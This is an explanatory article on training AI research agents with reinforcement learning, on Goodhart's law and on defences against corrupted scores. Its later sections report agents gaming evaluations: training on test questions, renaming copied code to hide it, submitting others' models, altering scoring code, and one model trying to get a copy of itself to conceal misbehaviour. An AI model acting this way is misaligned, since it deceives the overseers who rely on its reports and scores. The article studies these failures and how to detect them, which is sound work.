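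Noise would also do more harm when the score is a loss than when it is a kernel's running time. The running time hardly varies, but a small difference in loss may be due to the random seed. An objective that gives nearly all the credit to the highest score would often reinforce the luckiest attempt. The method also needs a graded score, and it produces a good solution to one problem without aiming to make the model better at others. *Frontis-MA1* likewise gives extra weight to the best attempt in each group. It trains a single model on many tasks, but most of them are Kaggle-style prediction problems.

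Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, tested whether gains on one task carry over to others. They trained a model on the history of code changes to suggest improvements to other software, including Alibaba's recommender system, which chooses what to show each user. A second model supplied the reward by predicting whether a change would help. On the task used for training, GRPO raised both the average reward and the best reward out of eight attempts. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight barely changed.

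A more accurate score made the loss of variety worse. The share of ideas from the most common family of methods was 49% when the predictor picked the better of two changes 55% of the time, and rose to 63% when it did so 83% of the time. A more accurate score gives the usually successful family a more consistent advantage, so training produces ideas from that family more often. If this holds elsewhere, better verifiers alone won't keep automated researchers trying a variety of methods.

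Zou and colleagues therefore lower the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea in each family. When the suggestions for the recommender system were built and run, the first suggestion worked 69% of the time with this correction, up from 68% without it. At least one of three suggestions worked 83% of the time, up from 79%. Both gains are modest. The second is larger, as one would expect, because variety helps more when a developer can try several ideas. Even without the correction, the model had most of its lead over human experts, who succeeded 32% of the time with one suggestion and 49% with three.

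## Reducing the cost of scoring experiments

A result can be easy to check and still cost too much to train on. To score one change to a language model's training recipe, for example, someone has to train a model with that change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated the cost for a typical reinforcement learning run with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and eight proposals for each situation:

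100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 experiments

Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, so the experiments would need:

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At the price Lin and colleagues use, $14.208 per GPU-hour, this comes to more than $16 million. A lower price would reduce the bill, but the experiments would still require 1,000 B200s for 48 days. A large AI company could afford that, but only because the model is so small. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the same experiments on a model with ten times as many of each would cost about $1.6 billion.

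Developers can reduce the cost by shrinking each experiment or by predicting most of the results. A predicted result gives a surrogate reward, and a real run gives an execution reward, the kind Si and colleagues used.

### Shrinking the experiment

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, started from 60 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. These have about four million examples each on average, and processing them takes up most of an agent's running time. The researchers couldn't simply keep a small sample of each dataset, because the human scores wouldn't apply to a different test set, and 60 tasks are few to train on. Their system, SandMLE, instead invents new tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples. Four language-model agents share the work:

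1. The first agent reduces a competition to its structure, such as the type of data and the number of categories. It moves this structure to a new subject, adds a difficulty, and writes a hidden rule that determines the correct label for each example.
2. The second writes a program that generates data following the rule. The program also trains several baselines, from simple to advanced, to set the scores needed for a median result and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
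3. The third writes the scoring program.
4. The fourth writes the task description and leaves out the answers.

For example, a competition to identify animals in wildlife photographs became a task to classify road damage in blurred pictures from a moving vehicle. The new task has 147 images, all generated by a program.

Automatic checks reduced 1,200 planned tasks to 912, and Zhou and colleagues used 848 of these for training. Programs ran in 14 seconds on average, compared with 196 seconds on the original competitions. If each attempt runs ten programs, a group of four attempts takes about ten minutes of running time instead of more than two hours.

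The reward includes partial credit. An agent earns up to 0.1 for formatting its reasoning correctly, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only formatting and gold medals, the largest model won half as many medals in later tests.

Those tests used 22 full-size Kaggle competitions that were not among the original 60. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of medals.

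| Qwen3 model | Before training | After imitating Claude on the 60 competitions | After reinforcement learning on SandMLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the advantage over imitation as 20.3% to 66.9%, but it amounts to one or two medals per model. It also depends on the program that organises the agent's attempts. The 30-billion-parameter model won three medals both before and after training with AIDE, but went from four to six with AIRA.

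On 62 competitions from MLE-Dojo, the same model's average HumanRank rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 with the benchmark's own agent program, but only from 26.0 to 28.7 with AIDE. With the benchmark's program, the share of valid submissions also rose, from 71% to 84%. If invalid submissions count as zero, that increase explains more than half of the gain in HumanRank.

So practice on tiny tasks seems to help with real ones, although part of what transfers is the ability to finish the task. This is still a broader result than Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's, because they tested each copy of their model on the same competition it was trained on.

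The method works only where a small dataset still poses a similar problem. An agent can practise classifying images with 150 examples, but nobody can pre-train a useful language model on 150 documents. Even for classification, an agent that has only worked with tiny datasets gets no practice at choosing methods that need a lot of data.

### Forecasting the result

The alternative is to ask a model how an experiment would turn out. In early work, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that without special training, leading models of the time, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than random guessing.

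Training can make language models better at predicting which of two methods will score higher. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods and used public leaderboards to determine which method in each pair had scored higher. After training on most of these pairs, a model with eight billion parameters chose correctly in 77.1% of the rest, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the same method when the order was reversed, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%.

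The trained model's accuracy fell to 46% on pairs from outside language processing, about the same as GPT-5's. Those pairs came from papers published since 2024, so the results were also less likely to be in the models' training data.

Published methods are also an easier test than a researcher's own ideas because outright failures seldom get published and newer methods usually beat older ones. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer method won. One version, trained by reinforcement learning to explain its choices, sometimes justified them by calling a method more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

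Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested forecasts closer to a researcher's daily decisions. They gathered 2,653 experiments from nine set-ups covering pre-training, post-training and inference. The experiments had taken 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the gain from each of a set of further changes, with or without records of earlier experiments.

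Rank correlation measured how closely the forecast order matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five set-ups, it averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. In a separate test on pre-training, records from other set-ups raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73.

The records made more difference than the choice of model. When Wang, Liu and colleagues compared 13 models on one set-up, the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the strongest without them (0.62). Making Claude Opus 5 reason for longer also helped much less than giving it records. A company that has kept the results of thousands of experiments, including the failures, may therefore forecast results much better than a newcomer using the same model.

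Sixteen forecasts cost about $6.30, while a typical experiment in the collection cost about $127. In one test, Claude chose three of 16 changes to try on a small language model. Results were measured in bits per byte, a form of loss that allows comparison between models that split text differently. On average, the best of three random choices was 0.0132 worse than the best change available. The best of Claude's three choices was 0.0028 worse without records and 0.0007 worse with them. That difference of 0.0021 is smaller than the seed noise in this set-up, which was about 0.0054, so most of the practical benefit came from using a forecast at all.

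Better forecasts also led to modestly better results over several rounds. In simulated research runs of 24 experiments each, starting with records from the same set-up raised the best gain by 15.8%.

### Training on forecasts

Lin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the forecasting study, turned these forecasts into a reward. Their method, LM2LM, uses three models. Qwen3.8-27B, the proposer, is trained to suggest changes to a language model's design or training recipe. GPT-6 Sol, whose parameters are frozen, predicts the gain from each change using a list of real experiments in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra writes the code for the few proposals that the researchers run.

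The gain is the loss with the standard recipe minus the loss with the change. The basic reward is:

reward = predicted gain / τ, limited to between −6 and 6

Each task has its own scale τ, which is the larger of the seed noise and the typical spread of the predicted gains. Dividing by τ prevents tasks with large changes in loss from dominating the training, and the limits reduce the influence of extreme forecasts.

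Three adjustments to the reward discourage useless proposals. A proposal that can't be implemented gets −6, a repeat of an earlier experiment gets one point less than the worst valid proposal in its group, and kinds of change that are rare within the group get a small bonus. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average. Lin and colleagues omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences between forecasts stay small.

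Here is an invented group of four proposals with a τ of 0.005. The bonus is zero because the three valid proposals are each of a different kind.

| Proposal | Predicted gain | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a different optimiser | 0.010 | 2.0 | +2.05 |
| End with a lower learning rate | 0.004 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Make some layers wider | −0.005 | −1.0 | −0.95 |
| Repeat an earlier experiment | Ignored | −2.0 | −1.95 |

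The predictor started with the results of 100 real experiments. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, Lin and colleagues ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains, 100 in total, and gave the predictor those results too. They chose these proposals because training was about to make them more common, so overestimating their gains would do the most harm.

By step 96, the predictor had scored about 25,000 proposals using 200 real experiments. The experiments and forecasts together cost $40,100, of which less than $1,000 was for the forecasts. Training the proposer cost another $16,100.

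The $16 million estimate is too high for a fair comparison because it is based on one of the more expensive tasks. The 200 real experiments averaged about 14 GPU-hours each. At that average, running all 25,000 proposals would have cost nearly $5 million, which is still far more than forecasting cost.

### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on ten tasks with combinations of model size and training budget that it hadn't seen. Seven used autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and three used diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens gradually. From these tasks they built 78 research situations, each with a history of real experiments. Every method made four proposals per situation, and they trained a model using each proposal that worked.

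For comparison, they used the original Qwen model and GPT-6 Sol, each with and without 300 real experiments in the prompt. In a separate test, they removed the Qwen3 family from the training tasks and the predictor's records, trained a new proposer, and tested it on Qwen3 models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, except for diffusion models, whose gains are in hundredths of a nat (another unit of loss) per token.

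| Proposer | Autoregressive, average | Autoregressive, best of four | Diffusion, average | Unseen Qwen3 family, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 11.4 | −4.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with records | 4.0 | 16.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol with records | 6.2 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| LM2LM | 17.1 | 23.4 | 7.1 | 53.7 |

Unlike Si and colleagues' training, LM2LM improved the best proposals as well as the average. The proposer also did better on average than GPT-6 Sol, the model whose forecasts trained it. GPT-6 Sol was apparently better at judging proposals with the help of records than at writing them, which fits Wei's observation that many tasks are easier to check than to do.

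But LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol is less general than the averages suggest. On autoregressive models, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of situations. Much of its lead comes from the Qwen3 family, where it averaged 67.6 and GPT-6 Sol with records averaged 29.8. LM2LM's training had included Qwen3 tasks. Without that family, LM2LM averaged 4.4 and the best of the other methods averaged 3.1. On NanoChat, a small public language model by Karpathy, GPT-6 Sol with records did better than LM2LM in all 17 situations.

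One likely reason is that some standard recipes left more room for improvement than others. The proposer learned to suggest an optimiser of the same type as Muon for Qwen3 and for OLMo-3, a different model family, whereas NanoChat already uses Muon. The optimiser helped in every Qwen3 proposal that used it and in 93% of the OLMo-3 ones. Knowing where a familiar improvement will work is useful, but it is different from discovering a new one.

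The result on the unseen family is the best evidence that the skill carries over, because giving the models records from other families hardly helped. However, the result comes from 12 situations in two tasks, and the Qwen3 models used the same training data and evaluation as OLMo-3, so much of the set-up wasn't new to the proposer.

### When the predictor gets no new experiments

To test whether the later experiments mattered, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer with a predictor that kept only its original 100 records. They then ran both models' proposals and measured pairwise accuracy, or how often the predictor picks the better of two proposals for the same situation (guessing would give 0.5).

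The predictor with fixed records started at 0.72 and fell to 0.37 by step 128. The one that received new results, including a fourth batch after step 96, stayed between 0.61 and 0.69. By then the two proposers were making different proposals, so Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with both sets of records. At step 128, accuracy was 0.44 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones.

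A predictor that knew nothing about the new proposals would score about 0.5. Accuracy fell below that because training favours proposals the predictor overrates, so a high forecast is increasingly likely to be a mistake.

For example, one change to NanoChat's training altered how many tokens the model processes between updates. The original records contained no experiment on this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of about +1 when its real value was about −1.5. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change grew from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the main run, the first batch of new experiments tested seven proposals with the change, and five made the model worse. The predicted reward then dropped to −1.66, and by step 64 the change appeared in 8% of NanoChat proposals.

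The choice of new experiments also matters. When Lin and colleagues picked them at random from the model's current proposals, the average gain on autoregressive models was 10.8, compared with 17.1 when they picked those with the highest forecasts. Much of the shortfall came from one misleading success. A change to how OLMo models process context had improved one training task, so the predictor began to favour it. The change came to make up 53% of the proposals in the OLMo tests, where it usually made results worse.

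The collapse in accuracy affected the final results less than one might expect, at least up to step 96. A proposer whose predictor had a fixed list of 200 experiments, chosen without regard to what the proposer was suggesting, still achieved an average gain of 14.8. Lin and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different seeds, so it is hard to say how much of the difference from 17.1 is luck. A broad set of records can evidently support a fairly short training run, but relying on old experiments becomes less safe as training continues.

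Forecasts can therefore greatly reduce the number of real experiments needed, but they can't replace experiments altogether. LM2LM brings back the learned judge that RLVR was meant to remove, and it works because real results can correct that judge. Even with these corrections, about a third of the proposals that training reinforced were worse than their group's average. One experiment per roughly 120 proposals was enough here, but most of the changes were variations on known techniques. More original ideas would have less in common with past experiments, so they would probably need more real runs.

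The experiments so far also cover a narrow part of AI research. The test models had between 115 and 486 million parameters, and nobody has checked whether the gains persist in much larger ones. The proposer could change the design, the optimiser and the training objective within limits set in advance, but not the training data. Lin and colleagues scored each proposal separately against a standard recipe. They didn't test the proposer on a full research campaign, in which it would also have to choose what to investigate, interpret unexpected results and decide when to abandon an idea.

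## How optimization corrupts the score, and how to detect it

LM2LM's predictor lost accuracy as training favoured the proposals it overrated, but scores from real experiments can become unreliable too. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something, an observation now called Goodhart's law. In AI research, for example, recipes with a lower validation loss may tend to produce more useful models, but that pattern may break down when an agent tries thousands of recipes to lower the loss.

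*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can corrupt a score: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In each, someone wants to increase G, the goal, but can only measure M, a proxy for it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart comes from luck. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random error:

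M = G + noise

Choosing the highest M favours a high G, but it also favours lucky noise, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality. Suppose an agent tries 100 training recipes that are all equally good, and the seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.003. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean:

2.5 × 0.003 = 0.0075

The winning recipe will therefore seem to lower the loss by about 0.0075, although it is no better than the others. To check, the developer can train the winner again with a new seed. The first run's luck doesn't affect the new run, so the expected gain is zero, and the chance of seeing a gain that large again is only about 0.6%. Four fresh runs would be enough to distinguish a real gain from luck, because their average has a standard error of 0.0015, and a real gain of 0.0075 would be five standard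 errors above zero.

In practice some recipes are better than others. The second column shows the results if the recipes' true quality also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

| | All recipes equally good | True quality varies |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gain of the winner | 0.0075 | 0.0090 |
| Expected gain in a fresh run | 0 | 0.0028 |

In the second case the search has found a real improvement, but one less than a third as large as its score implies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here, that means multiplying the apparent gain by 0.002² / (0.002² + 0.003²), or about 0.31. This gives a fair estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't help the agent choose a better winner.

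Luck does more damage when very large errors are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage is small if the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores can go with worse results. Seed noise is probably close to the bell curve case. Faults in scoring programs are closer to the second case, because a single leaked answer file can give a useless program a perfect score.

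Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide. Suppose the loss after 1,000 training steps has reliably predicted the final loss, so a developer saves compute by rewarding an agent for a low early loss. The agent discovers that it can lower the loss at step 1,000 by cutting the learning rate almost to zero just beforehand, but the model then learns little in the rest of its training. The earlier results did not reveal this problem because no ordinary recipe cut the learning rate so early.

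Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the developer's formula was too simple from cases where the process itself changes. The textbook collection is an example of the second kind, because only a full run repeats it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy usually rises with the goal, but the optimiser can raise the proxy without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned judge may reward length, and training against that judge produces longer answers that are no better. The same problem could arise when an automated researcher tries to raise a model's score on a multiple-choice science test. Models that know more science usually score higher, but the researcher can also raise the score by training the model to write its answers in the required format,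 which teaches it no science.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of colonial India, where the British authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In reinforcement learning, the developer wants better research, but training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If three honest attempts score 0.2 and a cheating attempt scores 1, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give one success among three failures. The 2022 paper described its models as too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, but warned that later ones might.

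Distinguishing the four forms matters for detection, even though they often occur together and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. Repeating a run exposes a lucky score, but it won't expose a recipe that games the early loss, a model that has learned only the answer format or a program that copies the answers, because these will score well every time.

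### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can carry out post-training without help. An agent gets a base model (one that has only been pre-trained), a benchmark, one H100 chip and ten hours. It can search the internet, but it gets no starter code, data or settings. It must find or write training data, train the model and submit the result, and it may run the scoring script any number of times.

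Each agent has 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks. The rules forbid training on the test questions, changing the scoring script and starting from a different model. A separate AI agent reads the code from each run, and if it detects forbidden data or a forbidden model, the run gets the base model's score.

The overall result is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to:

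1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are versions of the base models that their developers trained to follow instructions. The overall score gives the most weight to benchmarks on which that training helped least. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, scored 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for the official models.

| Benchmark | Weight | Base models | Base models, prompted with examples | Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official models |
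|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 0.22 | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.18 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.11 | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
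| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Overall | 1 | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Opus 4.6's entire lead over base models given worked examples in their prompts comes from function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. The lead is 5.1 points, and function calling contributes about 5.5. On the other six benchmarks combined, ten hours of training did slightly worse than the examples. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page describes the overall score as a measure of broad competence at post-training, which seems too generous to this agent.

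Some of the improvement over the bare base models also comes from formatting. Those models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required form. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily by fixing such problems. Going well beyond that would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or new methods.

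Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 23.2%. Developers have released much stronger models since, so 23.2% probably understates what agents can do now.

### Beating an official model on one benchmark

Agents beat the official models in three cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scored 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91% on function calling, against 84% for the official version. On GPQA, an agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 33%, against 31% for the official version. Rank and colleagues call the GPQA gain substantial, but chance typically moves a score on the test's 448 questions by about two points, and the 33% is the best of many attempts.

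The function-calling results are too large to be luck of this kind, but they don't show that the agents made better models overall. Google trained Gemma to hold conversations, reason, write code, use many languages and behave safely. The agent trained it only for function calling and was scored only on that, so its score would have been the same even if the model had forgotten how to hold a conversation. A company that replaced Google's version with the agent's would probably have a worse assistant.

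The overall comparison favours the agents for the same reason. Each official model took all seven tests, while the agents could train a different model for each test. To match Google's work, an agent would have to produce a single model that did well on all seven tests and on everything else users need.

### Cheating and honest mistakes

In an extended round of tests, Rank and colleagues' AI judge flagged 23 cases of contamination, in which benchmark material had found its way into the training data. The cases were of four kinds:

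- Agents trained directly on the benchmark's questions.
- They copied test questions into data that they presented as their own.
- They wrote training data aimed at particular questions the model had failed, or at the benchmark's grading criteria.
- They used a public dataset containing problems derived from the benchmark.

Agents also broke the rules in other ways. One agent submitted an official model as its own work after its training attempts failed. Another used an AI service to write training data, although the rules allowed that service only for scoring. In an earlier version of the test, with simpler instructions, an agent altered the scoring code.

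Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. This is plausible, but their results give it little support, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and had no flags.

Some of the violations look like mistakes. The public copy of the function-calling benchmark labels its test questions as "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on them. In another run, the same agent noted after two and a half hours that it wasn't allowed to generate data with the AI service, but did so at about seven hours. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the text the agent could still see.

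Other cases are harder to excuse. Opus 4.6 once copied functions from test problems and changed only their names, most likely to hide the copying. Gemini 3 Pro altered its model's configuration so that the scoring script would treat it as a different type of model, but reported this in its final message.

Honest overfitting breaks no rule. Examples are the search through 100 equal recipes and He and colleagues' autoresearch loop, whose later changes increasingly suited the data used for scoring. A fresh measurement corrects the score, and the agent needs no penalty. Deliberate gaming breaks a rule that the agent can still see, or exploits an obvious fault in the scoring, so the developer has to cancel the score and close the loophole. Both make the score too high, so reinforcement learning would reward training on mislabelled test questions just as strongly as copying them on purpose.

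Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed PostTrainBench's four rules against specific kinds of cheating and gave the agents less time. The agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test set. They probably cheated because they took the remaining instructions as permission to do anything that raised the score. Five runs is a very small sample, but developers can state the rules clearly with almost no effort.

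### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

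| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this rule would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the rule can underestimate its ability. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out produces an estimate between the other two, but a very uncertain one, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

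METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. So even experienced evaluators using a test with clear pass marks couldn't tell from its results alone whether the model could do about a day and a half of human work or nearly seven weeks of it.

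### Tests that reject correct work

A score can also be too low. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard test of programming ability, contains 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. A model gets the report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 to remove faulty tests, and three engineers reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad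 and checked for functionality that the report didn't describe. A further 5.1% had other faults.

These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If they were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, presumably because their training data included public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes. The tests required this setting, but the bug report didn't specify it.

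A training environment with the same faults would reward memory and penalise good work. If a hidden test accepts only one function name, three correct fixes and one broken fix may all score 0, and the model learns nothing from those four attempts. If one attempt happens to use the accepted name, training reinforces the guessed name.

How much faulty tests harm training in practice is less clear. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) studies the opposite fault, in which tests accept wrong solutions. It cites an audit that found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks open to exploitation, but also a preregistered experiment with GRPO on short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. A small model may seldom find the leaks, so leaky tests could affect a more capable model more.

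### Defences

Developers have several ways to detect a corrupted score, and each detects different problems.

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Fitting to the visible questions | Questions already in the training data | Some data, very little compute |
| Fresh seeds | Lucky runs | Any fault that recurs in every run | A few more runs of each promising result |
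| Larger-scale confirmation | Gains that disappear in bigger models | Good ideas that the small test rejected | Often as much as the whole search |
| Several metrics | A gain on one test that costs ability elsewhere | Abilities that no metric covers | Little compute, but someone must choose the metrics |
| Log audits | Rule-breaking and broken environments | Cheating that leaves no clear trace | Reading time and false alarms |
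| Rotating tasks | Memorised answers and old loopholes | Loopholes common to old and new tasks | Writing and checking new tasks |

Hidden tests are the easiest protection against overfitting that involves no cheating. In He and colleagues' autoresearch experiment, the loop lowered its own validation loss by 0.142 but the loss on other text by only 0.058, and nobody would have noticed the difference without testing on that other text. Hidden tests have to stay hidden, however, and GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work designed to reveal information about one of METR's. Repeated use also makes a hidden test less reliable, because choosing the best of many scores again favors lucky results.

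Hiding the questions from the agent doesn't help if the model has already seen them. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* added five copies of test questions to the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. Test scores jumped, but the effect diminished as training continued. When test questions enter late in training, as they did in PostTrainBench, the effect has less time to fade.

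Retraining the winner of a search with fresh random seeds helps correct for luck. After a 100-run search, retraining the winner four times adds only 4% to the compute used. In reinforcement learning, a developer could repeat only the attempts with unusually high scores, since these are the most likely to be lucky and have the most influence on training. PostTrainBench shows why single runs aren't enough. Opus 4.6's average on function calling had a standard deviation of about 18 points, and some agents' results varied far more. Most of the weaker agents had only one run on each task.

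Confirming a result on a larger model is the main defence against extremal Goodhart. The best evidence for doing this is Wen and colleagues' finding that the advantage of new optimisers shrank as models grew. But a good idea can fail this test if the developer doesn't adjust the settings for the larger model, as Qiu and colleagues showed. One run with ten times the parameters and ten times the text also uses as much compute as 100 small experiments, so developers can confirm only the few results they are thinking of adopting.

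Scoring a model on several metrics makes it harder to succeed by sacrificing one ability for another. For example, running each of PostTrainBench's trained models on all seven benchmarks would take little compute and would show what a model lost when it learned function calling.

Medicine provides direct evidence for this defence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes, with a second model rewarding it for completeness. The share of notes with at least three invented vital signs, such as a pulse nobody had measured, rose from 0.81% to 22.12%. The average rating from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell by 2.11 points on a scale from 0 to 18. The completeness score alone would not have revealed the problem. Opus 4.8 then revised the scoring rubric to penalise invented findings. After the original model was trained again with the new rubric, severe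 fabrication fell to 0.19% and the rating rose above its starting point. The higher rating is weaker evidence than the fall in fabrication, because Opus 4.8 both revised the rubric and rated the results.

Adding metrics doesn't remove the need for judgment. Once a metric is part of the reward, the agent can learn to game it, so developers should keep some metrics out of training. Some qualities may not show up in any benchmark. Lambert notes in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed very little on the main benchmarks when they came out in the same week, and that people learned which they preferred by using them.

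Developers can audit logs to see how an agent earned its score. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends recording every rollout in full, because successful cheating appears in the score only as an improvement. Developers can also use the records to investigate new questions about old runs without repeating them. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) applies this to PostTrainBench-style work by recording a digital fingerprint of every data source, so that someone can later check what each model was trained on. It also prevents the agent from changing the scoring scripts.

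The evidence for audits is strong, since people or AI judges found nearly all the cheating described here by reading what agents had done. Careful human audits are expensive. Having six reviewers check each of SWE-bench Verified's 138 difficult problems takes at least 828 reviews. AI judges cost much less, but they can miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge.

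Making audits part of the reward by penalising suspected cheats, as *Frontis-MA1* did, discourages obvious cheating but could also teach a model to cheat in ways the judge doesn't detect. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training against a model's written reasoning, because such training would reward the model for hiding its intentions. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see. If a later model appeared to cheat much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

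Rotating tasks limits how long a leaked answer or known loophole stays useful. Rank and colleagues plan to replace PostTrainBench's benchmarks as agents master them and to add newer base models. But scores from different versions are hard to compare, so a developer who wants to track progress has to run old and new tasks side by side for a while.

New benchmarks can also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The same paper found four tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, that accepted wrong solutions, and version 2.1 fixed none of them. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained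 reviewers grade. These are harder to leak or game, but human grading is far too slow and expensive for the thousands of attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

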